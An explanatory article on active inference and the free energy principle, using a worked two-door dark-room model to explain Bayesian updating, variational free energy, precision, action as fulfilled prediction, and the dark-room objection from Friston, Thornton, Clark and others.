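# Active inference and the dark room: how an agent infers, plans and learns by minimising surprise

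## The agent, the dark room and the terms needed

Active inference is a theory of perception, action and learning from theoretical neuroscience. It describes an agent, usually an animal, that holds a probabilistic model of what causes its sensations and acts so that its sensations fit that model. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed the theory since the mid-2000s, but it draws on older ideas. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) traces one of them to Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the 1860s described perception as unconscious inference. Another comes from the cyberneticists of the mid-twentieth century, who saw goal-directed action as reducing the gap between a desired state and the sensed state. Active inference combines the two ideas. When predictions and sensations disagree, an agent can revise its predictions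 or act to change its sensations.

Suppose an agent wakes in a dark room and does not know the way out. It feels a draught on its left side. That probably means there is an open door on the left, though the air could have come round from the right. The agent could sit still, press a light switch, or get up and walk towards the draught. To choose sensibly, it has to work out where the door probably is and what each action would lead to.

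### Two uses of the dark room

This literature uses dark rooms for two purposes, one of which is teaching. Darkness removes most of the evidence, so the agent has to rely on what it already believes, and a reader can follow the whole calculation. *the way you go depends a good deal on where you want to get*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that can go left into a dark room or right into a room with good food of an unknown kind. The agent gives probability 1/3 to entering the dark room and 1/6 to entering the food room and finding steak, but the food room is the more likely destination once the probabilities of all the possible dishes are added up. The example shows why the agent should compare whole actions rather than single outcomes.

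The dark room also serves as an objection to the claim that agents only minimise surprise. If they did, a dark and silent room would seem the best place for them, because nothing there would ever surprise them. Animals do not live like that. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, point out that play and exploration are central to many forms of life. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, add that people find such a room dreadfully boring after several hours and unbearable after days or weeks. They also reject the obvious reply that hunger would drive the occupant out. Someone lying still in the dark can predict very well that they will get hungrier, so the hunger adds little error to their predictions. The difficulty is to explain why minimising prediction error would make a person leave, as everyone agrees they would.

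The two uses of the dark room are easy to confuse. In a teaching example, the agent usually has preferences about where it ends up and weighs several plans. The agent in the objection has no preferences and only minimises surprise. A worked example in which the agent leaves the dark room therefore does not by itself answer the objection, because a preference for leaving may have been built into the example.

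### A room with two doors

The following model is small enough to work through by hand. It is made up, with numbers chosen for convenience, and does not come from a published study.

The room has a door on the left and a door on the right, and exactly one is ajar. The agent starts by giving each door a probability of 0.5 of being the ajar one. When it wakes, it feels a draught, which comes from the side of the ajar door with probability 0.8 and from the other side with probability 0.2. It can then take one of four actions.

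| Action | What the agent observes if the left door is ajar | What it observes if the right door is ajar |
|---|---|---|
| Sit | More darkness | More darkness |
| Press the light switch | The left door ajar | The right door ajar |
| Walk left | The outside | A bump |
| Walk right | A bump | The outside |

In the basic version, the draught comes only once, so the agent learns nothing new by sitting. The light is always accurate. Nothing the agent does changes which door is ajar. If it bumps into the shut door, it loses a step but can still turn round and walk to the other one.

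In the research literature, the model most closely resembles the T-maze, which van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) work through in detail in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*. Their agent starts at the centre of a maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm. It can go straight to an arm, or it can first visit a spot where a cue shows which arm holds the reward. Like the light switch, the cue is useful only for the information it gives. Mistakes matter more in the T-maze, because an agent that enters an arm has to stay there. The correct arm yields the reward with probability 0.98, and the wrong one yields a loss with the same probability.

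### The terms and their formulas

A hidden state is a fact about the world that causes the agent's sensations but that the agent does not observe directly. In the two-door room, the hidden state that matters is which door is ajar. The full state also includes where the agent stands and whether the light is on, but the agent always knows those. An observation is what the agent senses, such as the draught, the sight of a door or the bump. We write s for the hidden state, o for the observation, a for the action and p(o | s) for the probability of o given s.

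The agent's generative model is its joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations, including how states change under action. For a single moment it is a product of two factors:

p(o, s) = p(o | s) × p(s)

The factor p(s), the prior, is the probability the agent gives to a state before it takes the observation into account. The factor p(o | s), the likelihood, is the probability of each observation in each state. On waking, the agent therefore gives probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the combination "left door ajar, draught from the left" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to "right door ajar, draught from the left". The two combinations with a draught from the right have probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and the four probabilities add up to 1.

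When the agent acts, the model needs one more factor, for the way the state changes. Over two moments with one action between them, the set-up of van Oostrum and colleagues comes to this:

p(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂ | a₁) = p(s₁) × p(o₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p(o₂ | s₂)

Reading from left to right, the world starts in some state and produces an observation; the action takes it to a new state, and the new state produces another observation. The word "generative" refers to this forward run from causes to sensations. A sequence of actions that the agent considers is a policy. The two-door agent has four policies if it plans one step ahead and sixteen if it plans two, among them "press the switch, then walk left". (In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations.)

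The agent's model can be wrong. Pezzulo and colleagues distinguish it from the generative process, their term for how the environment actually works, which the organism cannot access directly. The two-door room is set up so that the model and the process match, but an agent in a real building might expect draughts to be more reliable than they are, or fail to consider a third door.

Perception runs the model backwards, from sensations to causes. The posterior, p(s | o), is the probability that the agent gives to a state after it has taken the observation into account. Bayes' rule defines it:

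p(s | o) = p(o | s) × p(s) / p(o), where p(o) = Σₛ p(o | s) × p(s)

The agent multiplies each state's prior by the probability of the observation given that state, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The total, p(o), is the probability of the observation under the model as a whole. For a draught from the left it is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When there are very many states, this sum can be impossible to compute, and active inference then uses variational free energy, a computable upper bound on surprise. In this literature, "belief" means a probability distribution over hidden states, whether or not the agent is aware of anything.

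Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the agent's model:

surprise(o) = −ln p(o)

An observation that the model makes certain has a surprise of zero, and surprise rises without limit as the probability falls. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The first draught from the left has a surprise of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the agent already knew that the left door was ajar, the same draught would have a surprise of only 0.22, and a draught from the right would have 1.61. The left draught is physically the same in both cases, but its surprise differs because surprise depends on the model as much as on the observation. This is why Pezzulo and colleagues can call being out of water a surprising state for a fish.

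Surprise in the technical sense is different from the feeling of being surprised. Friston and colleagues give the example of someone who perceives a pink elephant in the middle of a room. The person is astonished, but "pink elephant" may still be the interpretation that keeps technical surprise lowest, given the shapes and colours reaching the eyes and everything the person has learned.

Entropy is the average surprise of outcomes drawn from a distribution, and it measures uncertainty:

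H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) × ln p(x)

Before the agent wakes, the side of the draught has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the largest value possible for two outcomes. It would still be 0.50 nats for an agent that knew which door was ajar, because draughts are unreliable. In a dark, silent room where nothing changes, the sensory signal has an entropy of zero, but an occupant's average surprise can be higher. If its model gives darkness a probability of 0.01, each dark moment carries a surprise of about 4.6 nats. Friston and colleagues distinguish between the entropy of sensations alone and average surprise relative to a model, and Friston's answer to the dark-room objection depends on this distinction.

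The last quantity is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) × ln [q(x) / p(x)]

The KL divergence of q from p is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose q is the forecast for the draught when the left door is ajar (0.8 for left, 0.2 for right), and p is the forecast of an agent that does not know which door is ajar (0.5 for each). The divergence of q from p is then 0.19 nats. Swapping q and p gives 0.22 nats, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

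### Predictive processing, active inference and the free energy principle

People who raise the dark room problem often criticise one theory while defenders answer for another. Predictive processing is the family of theories in which the brain predicts its input and reduces prediction error. Its best-known form, predictive coding, is a proposal about circuits in which predictions pass down through the levels of the cortex and errors pass up. Pezzulo and colleagues call predictive coding a model of perception and describe how active inference extends it, first with reflexes that make predictions about the body come true and later with policies. The free energy principle is the more general claim that any system that persists can be described as minimising variational free energy. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, observes that it is closely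 related to older ideas such as Bayesian inference, predictive coding and active learning, and in some cases subsumes them. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) treat the principle as a framework that produces testable hypotheses, not as a testable hypothesis itself. If they are right, experimental evidence against predictive coding would not refute the free energy principle, and evidence for predictive coding would do little to confirm it.

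Writers disagree about how much predictive processing covers. The entry on it at the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, limits the theory to perception and leaves action to active inference. Yet Sun and Firestone target the version held by the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who wants predictive processing to cover "perception and action and everything mental in between". Allen and Friston (2018), in *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, warn that theorists who assume a single account of prediction in the brain will reach very different conclusions depending on which variant they start from.

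An answer to the dark room problem can work for one theory and not another, as an exchange in 2020 shows. Sun and Firestone attacked predictive processing, and Seth and colleagues replied with expected free energy, a score used in active inference that favours policies that gather information. That may well get an active inference agent out of the dark room. It doesn't help a theory on which the brain only reduces its current prediction error, so a defender of that theory would need another answer.

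### What the theory has to explain

The agent in the two-door room has felt a draught from the left. It needs to infer how far to shift its belief towards the left door from 0.5, given that draughts mislead one time in five. It also needs to choose what to do. Walking left at once might take it outside or into a closed door. Turning on the light would show which door is ajar, but would leave the agent where it is. Sitting still is the most predictable option, and nothing in the model so far makes the outside better than the room. Finally, the agent needs to learn. It was given the figure of 0.8 for the reliability of draughts, but an animal has to find out from experience how far to trust a draught, and perhaps also what is worth leaving a room for.

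## Inferring the causes of sensations and carrying beliefs forward

Bayes' rule determines how much the draught should change the agent's belief in the two-door room. Using the joint probabilities already worked out, a draught from the left gives the left door a posterior of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. This equals the reliability of the draught only because the agent began with even odds. When one state is much rarer than the other, the prior can outweigh even good evidence. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a hundred and a test that detects 95% of cases but also gives a positive result for 15% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only a 6% chance of having the disease.

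An active inference agent instead reaches 0.8 by starting with a guess at the posterior and improving it until variational free energy is as low as possible. This method is needlessly indirect for two doors and becomes useful only in much larger models.

### From Helmholtz to free energy

Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, credits Helmholtz with realising that the image on the retina is ambiguous and that perceivers need prior knowledge to interpret it. For instance, when one object hides part of another, the image doesn't show the shape of the hidden part. The psychologist Richard Gregory later compared a percept to a scientific hypothesis, and *Prediction, perception and agency* places present-day predictive theories in the same tradition.

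The mathematics came from machine learning. In *The Helmholtz Machine* (1995), Dayan, Hinton and colleagues studied generative models in which any one pattern of data could have arisen in exponentially many ways. Adding up all those ways is infeasible for a large model, so they used a bound on the probability of the data that is much easier to compute. Free energy is that bound with its sign reversed.

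Predictive coding came from work on vision. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) starts from the model of the visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. Some units in their network estimate what is in the image, and others hold the difference between the input and what those estimates predict. After training on natural images, the network had learned features like those that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to. It also offered an explanation for why some neurons respond to a short bar but stop responding when the bar is longer. In natural scenes a short edge is usually part of a longer one, so the network can predict a long bar well from its surroundings and has little error to signal.

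Friston's 2005 paper joined the two lines of work. In it, perception and learning both minimise free energy, and predictive coding is one way a brain can do this. Friston and Bogacz write F for the negative of free energy and maximise it. The rest of this account follows the more recent convention of writing F for free energy itself and minimising it.

### Free energy as a bound on surprise

Let q(s) be any probability distribution over hidden states. It stands for the agent's current guess, however good or bad. The variational free energy of that guess, after observation o, is

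F(q, o) = Σₛ q(s) × ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

The agent can work this out from its guess and its generative model, without knowing the true posterior. To see what F measures, replace p(o, s) with p(s | o) × p(o), which is the same thing by the product rule. The logarithm then splits into two parts. Because q adds up to 1, the part containing p(o) comes out of the sum:

F = KL(q ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

The first term is the KL divergence of the guess from the true posterior, and the second is the surprise of the observation. A KL divergence is never negative, so F is never smaller than surprise, and the two are equal only when the guess matches the true posterior exactly. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) make the same argument in reverse, starting from the fact that the divergence is at least zero and expanding it to arrive at F.

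Suppose the agent feels the draught from the left and ignores it, keeping its belief at 0.5. Then

F = 0.5 × ln (0.5 / 0.4) + 0.5 × ln (0.5 / 0.1) = 0.916 nats

If it moves to 0.8 instead,

F = 0.8 × ln (0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × ln (0.2 / 0.1) = 0.693 nats

The second figure is the surprise of the draught, −ln 0.5, so the agent cannot lower it by revising its belief further. The difference of 0.223 nats between the two figures is the KL divergence of the old belief from the correct posterior.

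Splitting the joint probability the other way, as p(o | s) × p(s), gives a second reading of the same quantity:

F = KL(q ‖ p(s)) − Σₛ q(s) × ln p(o | s)

The first term is complexity, which measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior. The second is accuracy, the log-probability of the observation averaged over the agent's beliefs. Accuracy is at most zero and usually negative, so subtracting it usually increases F. A good explanation fits the observation while moving beliefs no further from the prior than necessary, which Da Costa and colleagues liken to Occam's razor.

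| Belief in "left" after the draught | Complexity | Accuracy | F | Divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | −0.362 | 0.730 | 0.037 |
| 1.0 | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 |

With these numbers, jumping to certainty is exactly as bad as ignoring the draught. The certain agent fits the evidence best, but it has moved too far from its prior because of one unreliable clue.

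De Vries also writes F as the average energy minus the entropy of the guess, where the energy of a state is −ln p(o, s). For a belief of 0.8, this gives 1.19 − 0.50 = 0.69. This form matches the free energy of statistical physics, which explains the name. The entropy term is also why the agent doesn't put all its belief in the most likely state, since a spread-out guess has more entropy, which lowers F.

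Improving a guess can only close the gap between F and surprise. Whatever the agent believes about the doors, the draught's surprise stays at 0.693 under the present model. To lower surprise itself, the agent would have to act to get different observations or learn a model that predicts its observations better.

### Why the agent settles for a bound

In the two-door room, the sum for p(o) has two terms, so the agent doesn't need a bound. But the sum grows quickly as unknown quantities are added. De Vries considers a small model with 80 unknown quantities, each of which can take ten values. The sum then has 10⁸⁰ terms, and Bayes' rule needs this sum to give a posterior. The agent that Da Costa and colleagues describe has to sum over every policy and every sequence of hidden states, and also integrate over the possible values of its likelihoods.

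F also contains a sum over states, so writing it down does not by itself save any work. The agent saves work by limiting the guesses it considers. A common limit is the mean-field approximation, in which q is a product of separate distributions, one for each unknown. De Vries's 80 unknowns then need 800 probabilities instead of 10⁸⁰. If each factor in the generative model involves only a few unknowns, the sum in F also breaks into short sums. The agent can then improve its beliefs about one unknown at a time while keeping its beliefs about the others fixed.

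When q is restricted to a family of distributions, the agent's best guess may be wrong. Van Oostrum and colleagues show that minimising F gives the exact posterior when q can be any distribution. If the true posterior lies outside the permitted family, F stays above surprise, and the agent can't tell by how much, because measuring the gap would require the posterior it couldn't compute.

De Vries thinks F is more than a bound. He regards Bayes' rule as the special case of minimising F in which the data are the only constraint on the guess. He also reads the divergence term as the effort of solving the problem, so a poorer model with easy inference may achieve a lower F than a better model with hard inference. That point is useful for someone designing a robot, but the divergence measures the error in the answer, not the time or energy spent finding it. A slow method that reaches the exact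 posterior has a divergence of zero.

### Carrying a belief to the next moment

Now let a fresh draught come at every step, each one misleading with probability 0.2 independently of the others. After the first draught from the left, the agent's belief is 0.8. If the ajar door stays the same, that posterior becomes the prior for the second draught. When the second also comes from the left, the belief rises to

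(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.941

Each left draught multiplies the odds on the left door by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 and then 16:1. A draught from the right would divide them by four, cancelling one left draught. The second left draught is less surprising than the first, at 0.386 nats against 0.693, because the agent now considers a left draught more likely. This assumes the draughts are independent. If one long gust caused both, the second would be no new evidence, and an agent that counted the gust twice would be overconfident.

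A posterior cannot always serve as the next prior unchanged. It describes the room at the time of the first draught, and the room may be different by the time of the second. Suppose that between steps the ajar door swings shut and the other one opens with probability 0.1. Before it feels the second draught, the agent has to allow for this. The left door may have been ajar and stayed so, or the right door may have been ajar and the two have switched:

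0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The prior for the second draught is therefore 0.74. A second draught from the left raises it to

(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.592 / 0.644 = 0.919

which is a little below the 0.941 of the room where nothing changes. Van Oostrum and colleagues give the general form of the update:

q(sₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) × Σₛₜ₋₁ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × q(sₜ₋₁)

The sum on the right applies the transition model to the old belief, given the last action. The likelihood then reweights the result using the new observation. The formula uses the sign ∝, meaning "proportional to", because it omits the final division by the total. The agent needs to remember only its latest belief, since that already contains all the information from past observations about the present state.

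If the draughts stop, the agent applies only the transition step. Its belief in "left" then falls from 0.8 to 0.74, 0.69 and 0.65, and on towards 0.5, because an old clue becomes weaker evidence about a room that keeps changing. The possibility of change also keeps the belief from rising above about 0.964, however many left draughts arrive in a row. An agent can also run the transition step forward to predict future states, which it will need to do to compare policies.

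New evidence also changes the agent's beliefs about the past. In the room with switching doors, the probability it assigns to the left door having been ajar at the first step rises from 0.8 to 0.919 after the second draught from the left. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, the agent revises its beliefs about past, present and future states together each time it receives an observation.

A mean-field approximation can make the agent far too confident here. In the room where the ajar door never changes, an agent that has felt a single left draught might hold one belief about the door now and a separate belief about the door a step later. If both beliefs are uncertain, their product gives some probability to "left now, right later". That combination is impossible under the model, so F is infinite. The agent reaches its lowest possible F, 0.916, by being certain of the left door at both moments,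 even though the draught misleads one time in five. Da Costa and colleagues use a mean-field approximation partly because it is easier to teach, but they note that the standard software had already moved to a different approximation, which is nearly as simple and gives more accurate beliefs.

### Continuous quantities and precision

A door is either ajar or shut, but many hidden states vary continuously. Suppose the agent expects the room to be at 20 °C, with a variance of 4, and its skin senses 14 °C, with a variance of 1. Both distributions are Gaussian (bell curves). The precision of each is one divided by its variance, so the expectation has a precision of 0.25 and the sensation has a precision of 1. Under Bayes' rule the precisions add, and the posterior mean is the average of the two temperatures weighted by precision:

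precision = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so variance = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

mean = (0.25 × 20 + 1 × 14) / 1.25 = 15.2

The agent's estimate is much closer to what it sensed than to what it expected, because the sensation was four times as precise. The agent is also more certain than it would be with either source alone. If its skin were numb and the sensory variance were 16, the same reading would lower the estimate only to 18.8.

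The prediction error is the sensed temperature minus the predicted one, which here is 14 − 20 = −6. The agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of that error, and the fraction is the precision of the sensation divided by the total precision:

20 + (1 / 1.25) × (−6) = 15.2

Free energy gives the same answer. Bogacz simplifies the problem by letting the agent hold a single best estimate m instead of a whole distribution. Apart from terms that do not depend on m, free energy is then

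½ × [(m − 20)² / 4 + (14 − m)² / 1]

Each term is a squared prediction error weighted by precision: the first compares the estimate with the prior, and the second compares the sensation with the estimate. The total is 18 if the agent keeps the prior value of 20, 4.5 if it adopts the sensed value of 14, and reaches its minimum of 3.6 at an estimate of 15.2. There, the two weighted errors are equal (4.8 / 4 = 1.2 and 1.2 / 1 = 1.2) and push the estimate in opposite directions. So an agent that has minimised prediction error may still have some left. The compromise depends on precision at every step, and Bogacz suggests that attention could work by changing precision, with attention to a feature reducing the variance the brain assigns to it.

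An agent that keeps only a single best estimate loses the variance of 0.8, although here it can recover the variance from how sharply free energy curves around the minimum. Bogacz defends this simplification by pointing to binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different image in each eye see one interpretation at a time.

The recursive update also works for temperatures. If the room's temperature drifts between readings with a variance of 1, the agent's variance grows from 0.8 to 1.8 before the next reading. A second reading of 14 then brings the estimate to 14.4. If the agent had treated the room as constant, it would have given its old estimate more weight and moved only to 14.7.

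The calculation is harder when the relationship between sensations and their causes is nonlinear. In Bogacz's main example, an animal estimates the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects, which is proportional to the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3 but senses a light intensity of 2, which alone would suggest a size of about 1.4. With both variances equal to 1, its best estimate is about 1.6. The expected size has little influence because food of size 3 should reflect an intensity of 9, far above the 2 it senses. The exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so a few numbers cannot describe it fully, and normalising it requires an integral that Bogacz considers hard for a simple biological system to compute. The animal can find the best estimate much more easily, by starting at 3 and repeatedly adjusting its estimate in the direction that lowers free energy.

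### What the theory claims about neurons

Bogacz turns these adjustments into a small circuit. One unit holds the estimate, a second holds the error between estimate and prior, and a third holds the error between sensation and estimate. The error units push the estimate up or down until their influences balance. Connection strengths, which change slowly, store the expected size and the variances. Every unit uses only signals that reach it directly, which Bogacz treats as a minimum requirement for a plausible brain circuit. Friston's original network did not fully meet Bogacz's requirements, so Bogacz modified it. He presents the result as one of many possible implementations.

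Friston applies predictive coding to the whole sensory cortex, and proposes that backward connections carry the predictions and forward connections carry the errors. The estimates at one level serve as priors for the level below, so recognising a face would strengthen expectations about where its edges lie. On this account, the cortex's electrical response to a stimulus is largely a temporary prediction error, which shrinks as estimates at higher levels explain the stimulus better.

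Friston argues that such a scheme needs a hierarchy, forward and backward connections with different roles, and synapses that change when the neurons they connect are active together. The cortex has all of these, at least in outline. But anatomists had already described them, and Friston reviews their findings before he derives the same list from his model. The match shows that the theory is compatible with the anatomy, but it would be stronger evidence if he had predicted something that nobody knew.

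In *Cortical circuits for perceptual inference*, Friston and Kiebel (2009) explicitly assume that cortical circuits evolved to perform inference, then ask how they might do it. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish the principle of active inference, which they derive from general assumptions about living systems, from the process theory, their hypothesis about how brains carry it out. In this theory, each possible hidden state has its own population of neurons, whose average voltage follows the slope of free energy and whose firing rate represents the state's probability. They report that simulations of this kind reproduce a wide range of recorded brain responses, such as the weaker response to a repeated stimulus. They claim only a degree of "face validity" for this result, which seems right because a quite different circuit might produce the same recordings.

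Their version also uses the term "prediction error" for a different quantity. This quantity is still a slope of free energy, but it comes from a model with discrete states, and Da Costa and colleagues warn that it is not the error of predictive coding. *Neural Elements for Predictive Coding* finds that even predictive coding theories use different algorithms, though they agree that the brain generates a hierarchical model of its world and that errors refine it. A recording of neurons that respond to unexpected input would therefore support the general idea without showing which calculation the neurons perform.

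## Action under the same principle and the dark-room objection, 2009 to 2012

Revising beliefs cannot make an observation less surprising, so inference alone could not bring F below 0.693 nats after the draught. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) described how an agent can also lower F by acting to change what it observes. This extended a theory of perception to behaviour and invited the dark-room objection.

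### Changing the observation instead of the belief

In the earlier temperature example, the agent expected 20 °C, sensed 14 °C and settled on an estimate of 15.2 °C, with a free energy F of 3.6 (leaving out constants here and below). If the room has a radiator and the agent walks towards it until its skin senses 15.2 °C, the sensation matches the estimate and F falls to 2.88. The warmer sensation then pulls the estimate up to about 16.2 °C, the agent walks a little further to match it, and so on until the sensation and the estimate both reach 20 °C and F is zero. Since 20 °C is also the most probable reading under the agent's model, the agent has lowered surprise as well as F.

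F is complexity minus accuracy, and complexity depends only on the agent's beliefs. Action can therefore lower F only by raising accuracy, which means bringing observations closer to what the agent already believes. Let a be the number of steps the agent has taken towards the radiator, each of which warms its skin by one degree. The agent changes a in the direction that makes F fall:

da/dt = −∂F/∂a = −(∂o/∂a) × Π × (o − m)

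Here m is the estimate, Π is the precision of the sensation, and ∂o/∂a is how much the observation changes for a small change in action. At the start, the rule gives −1 × 1 × (14 − 15.2) = 1.2, so the agent moves towards the radiator, slowing down as the sensation approaches the estimate. *Perception and self-organized instability* (2012) gives essentially this rule for many sensory signals at once.

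### Movement as a prediction that reflexes fulfil

An animal usually changes what it observes by moving its body. A standard theory of motor control holds that the brain works out which muscle commands would produce the result it wants, and uses a copy of those commands to predict what it will feel. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) proposes that the motor cortex sends predictions rather than commands. These predictions concern proprioception, the sense of muscle length and joint position. The spinal cord compares the predicted signal with the incoming one, and the difference excites motor neurons, which contract the muscle until the prediction comes true. The body therefore moves to fit the prediction, whereas in perception the brain revises a wrong prediction to fit what it senses. The knee-jerk reflex uses the same spinal circuit. A tap on the tendon stretches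 the muscle, the sensed length differs from the predicted one, and the leg kicks.

In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025) explain that a "prediction" here concerns the signal arriving now and need not be a forecast, and that the force on the muscle drops to zero once signal and prediction agree. They propose that, because nerve signals arrive late, the nervous system also represents velocities and accelerations, which let it project a short time ahead.

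Precision determines whether a prediction leads to movement. For example, an agent might reach for a light switch by expecting its elbow to be at 90 degrees while signals from its muscles indicate 30. If the signals have a precision of 1 and the expectation has a precision of 9, the agent's estimate is 84 degrees, and the 54-degree error between the estimate and the signals drives the arm. If the expectation has a precision of only 1/9, the estimate is 36 degrees, and the 6-degree error drives the arm much more weakly. To move briskly, the agent has to believe, wrongly, that its arm is already most of the way there. Friston and colleagues accept this mismatch as part of the scheme. Their agent's model contains no actions, only expectations about how things will move, and action conceals the difference between those expectations and the world.

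Adams and colleagues checked their proposal against anatomy. In the visual system, connections that carry signals up the hierarchy drive their targets, while those that run down it mostly modulate them. If the motor cortex sent commands, its descending connections should be driving, but they look more like modulating ones. Parr and colleagues add that the primary motor cortex has few cells in the layer where errors from lower levels usually arrive, as one would expect if the spinal cord had already dealt with most of them. They also identify precision with the strength of reflexes, and cite the exaggerated reflexes of people with damage to the descending motor pathways. This clinical evidence is less decisive than the anatomy because, as they acknowledge, theorists of a related school explain stiffness after a stroke without precision, by a shift in the muscle length at which the reflex begins.

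### A car that expects to reach the hilltop

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel showed that an agent can minimise surprise without ever being still. Their first agent expected to travel along a Lorenz attractor, a butterfly-shaped path that never settles down, in an environment where everything left alone came to rest. Its expectations were so precise, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0003, that it kept itself moving along the path even when an outside force pushed it.

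Their main test was the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to park near the top of one hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight there. It must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The usual solution assigns a value to each position and speed, according to the rewards that can follow from it. Friston and colleagues used no reward and no values. They trained the agent to expect the right motion, in three steps:

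1. They added forces to the landscape that carried the car from wherever it started to the parking place.
2. They put the agent in this landscape for 16 trials with its own actions switched off. Random pushes knocked the car about, and the agent learned how the car moved.
3. They removed the helpful forces, stopped the learning and switched action on.

The car backed up the opposite slope, gathered speed, climbed to the parking place and used a little force to stay there. A simulated gust of wind hardly disturbed it, because the agent did not expect wind and acted to cancel its effects. When the researchers lowered the precision of the learned expectations, the car first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then wavered at the bottom of the valley, and finally could no longer overcome gravity. They compare this decline to the reduced movement seen in Parkinson's disease and suggest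 that dopamine may encode precision.

The researchers concede that a critic could say they had "done all the hard work" by designing the training landscape. They reply that the desired states are in the experimenter's mind, while the agent only has to perceive and predict. That is a fair description of the mechanism, and the simulation does show that expectations can do what values usually do. But it can't explain why an animal has one expectation and not another. If the researchers had trained the car in a landscape that led to the bottom of the valley, it would have gone there and stayed.

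### "Head for a dark room"

The same paper records an early version of the dark-room objection. The paper's argument for minimising surprise starts from the fact that animals exist. An animal survives only in a limited range of states, as a fish does in water, so the distribution of its states must have low entropy. Entropy is the average of surprise over a long enough time, so an animal that lasts must keep its average surprise low. Friston and his co-authors report that friends and colleagues who hear this "invariably" answer that, in that case, they should close their eyes or head for a dark room.

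They agree in one sense, calling it a nice description of going to bed. But they reply that nobody can stay in the dark indefinitely, because there is no state in which an animal can rest forever. The person will eventually become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, and those are surprising states.

Closing one's eyes fails for a separate reason. The argument concerns the entropy of the animal's states, and a sensory signal that varies little guarantees low entropy in those states only if the senses track them. The paper assumes that natural selection has given animals senses that do. This assumption rules out closing one's eyes, but not staying in a dark room, where even accurate senses detect little.

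The reply about dehydration is also incomplete because, as Sun and Firestone point out, hunger in the dark is predictable. For hunger to still count as surprising, the animal must have a standing expectation of being fed that persists even when it predicts hunger over the next few hours. Friston made that idea explicit in his next exchanges with critics.

### Thornton's questions about the model

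Thornton (2010), in *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle*, asks where the structure of the agent's model comes from, and does not mention dark rooms. Any sensory data could have many causes, at several levels of description, and the data alone are not enough to determine which is right. What a brain can infer depends on the range of causes its model allows, and Thornton finds no principle in the theory that fixes this range. An agent whose model contains two doors could refine its beliefs about them forever without considering a hatch in the ceiling. Friston had written that systems whose internal structure matches the environment achieve a tighter bound on surprise. Thornton considers this circular, because agents could form a matching structure only if they already had one. He also asks what free energy explains that surprise doesn't.

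Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, answers that priors resolve ambiguity, that learning can prune a model's structure as well as adjust its parameters, and that natural selection improves models over generations. He adds that free energy matters because an agent can compute it but cannot compute surprise. This last point is sound as an account of mechanism, but it doesn't answer Thornton's question of why reducing surprise should lead to sensible behaviour. Whether it does depends on the model, and Friston relies heavily on evolution to explain where the model's structure comes from.

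### The dilemma and the four robots

Friston and Thornton continued the argument in 2012 in a dialogue with Andy Clark. They borrowed its form from the opening of Arthur Eddington's 1920 book on relativity, with Friston as the physicist, Thornton as the information theorist and Clark as the philosopher.

Thornton imagines arriving at a football match and finding the players running round the edge of the pitch. He could reduce his surprise by deciding he is at an athletics meeting. But the scene surprised him only because he had expected football. Surprise depends on an interpretation, so the aim of reducing surprise cannot by itself explain how the interpretation arose.

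From this he builds a dilemma. If agents can have any model, some model will make any behaviour count as reducing surprise, and the principle is true by definition. If agents have no model and judge surprise only by how often each raw sensation occurs, the principle has content but absurdly implies that they should block their senses, or find the nearest dark room and never move again.

Thornton describes four robots, MIN1 to MIN4, to show how much depends on the model. Their job is to film football. All four minimise surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. In his example, a patch of pink pixels appears in the top right corner of the image.

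| Robot | What it bases probabilities on | Its surprise at the pink patch | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | How light falls on solid objects | Intermediate | Moves about to sharpen the edge of the patch and crashes into a barrier |
| MIN2 | The overall statistics of the image | Very low | Nothing |
| MIN3 | Local texture, from neighbouring pixels | High | Wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
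| MIN4 | The world much as people understand it, including the rules of football | Extremely high, because it recognises a pink elephant on the pitch | Flees |

Someone who knew only that the robots minimise surprise could not have predicted any of this behaviour. Thornton says the list could go on indefinitely, and that a principle compatible with every behaviour on it explains little about how animals adapt.

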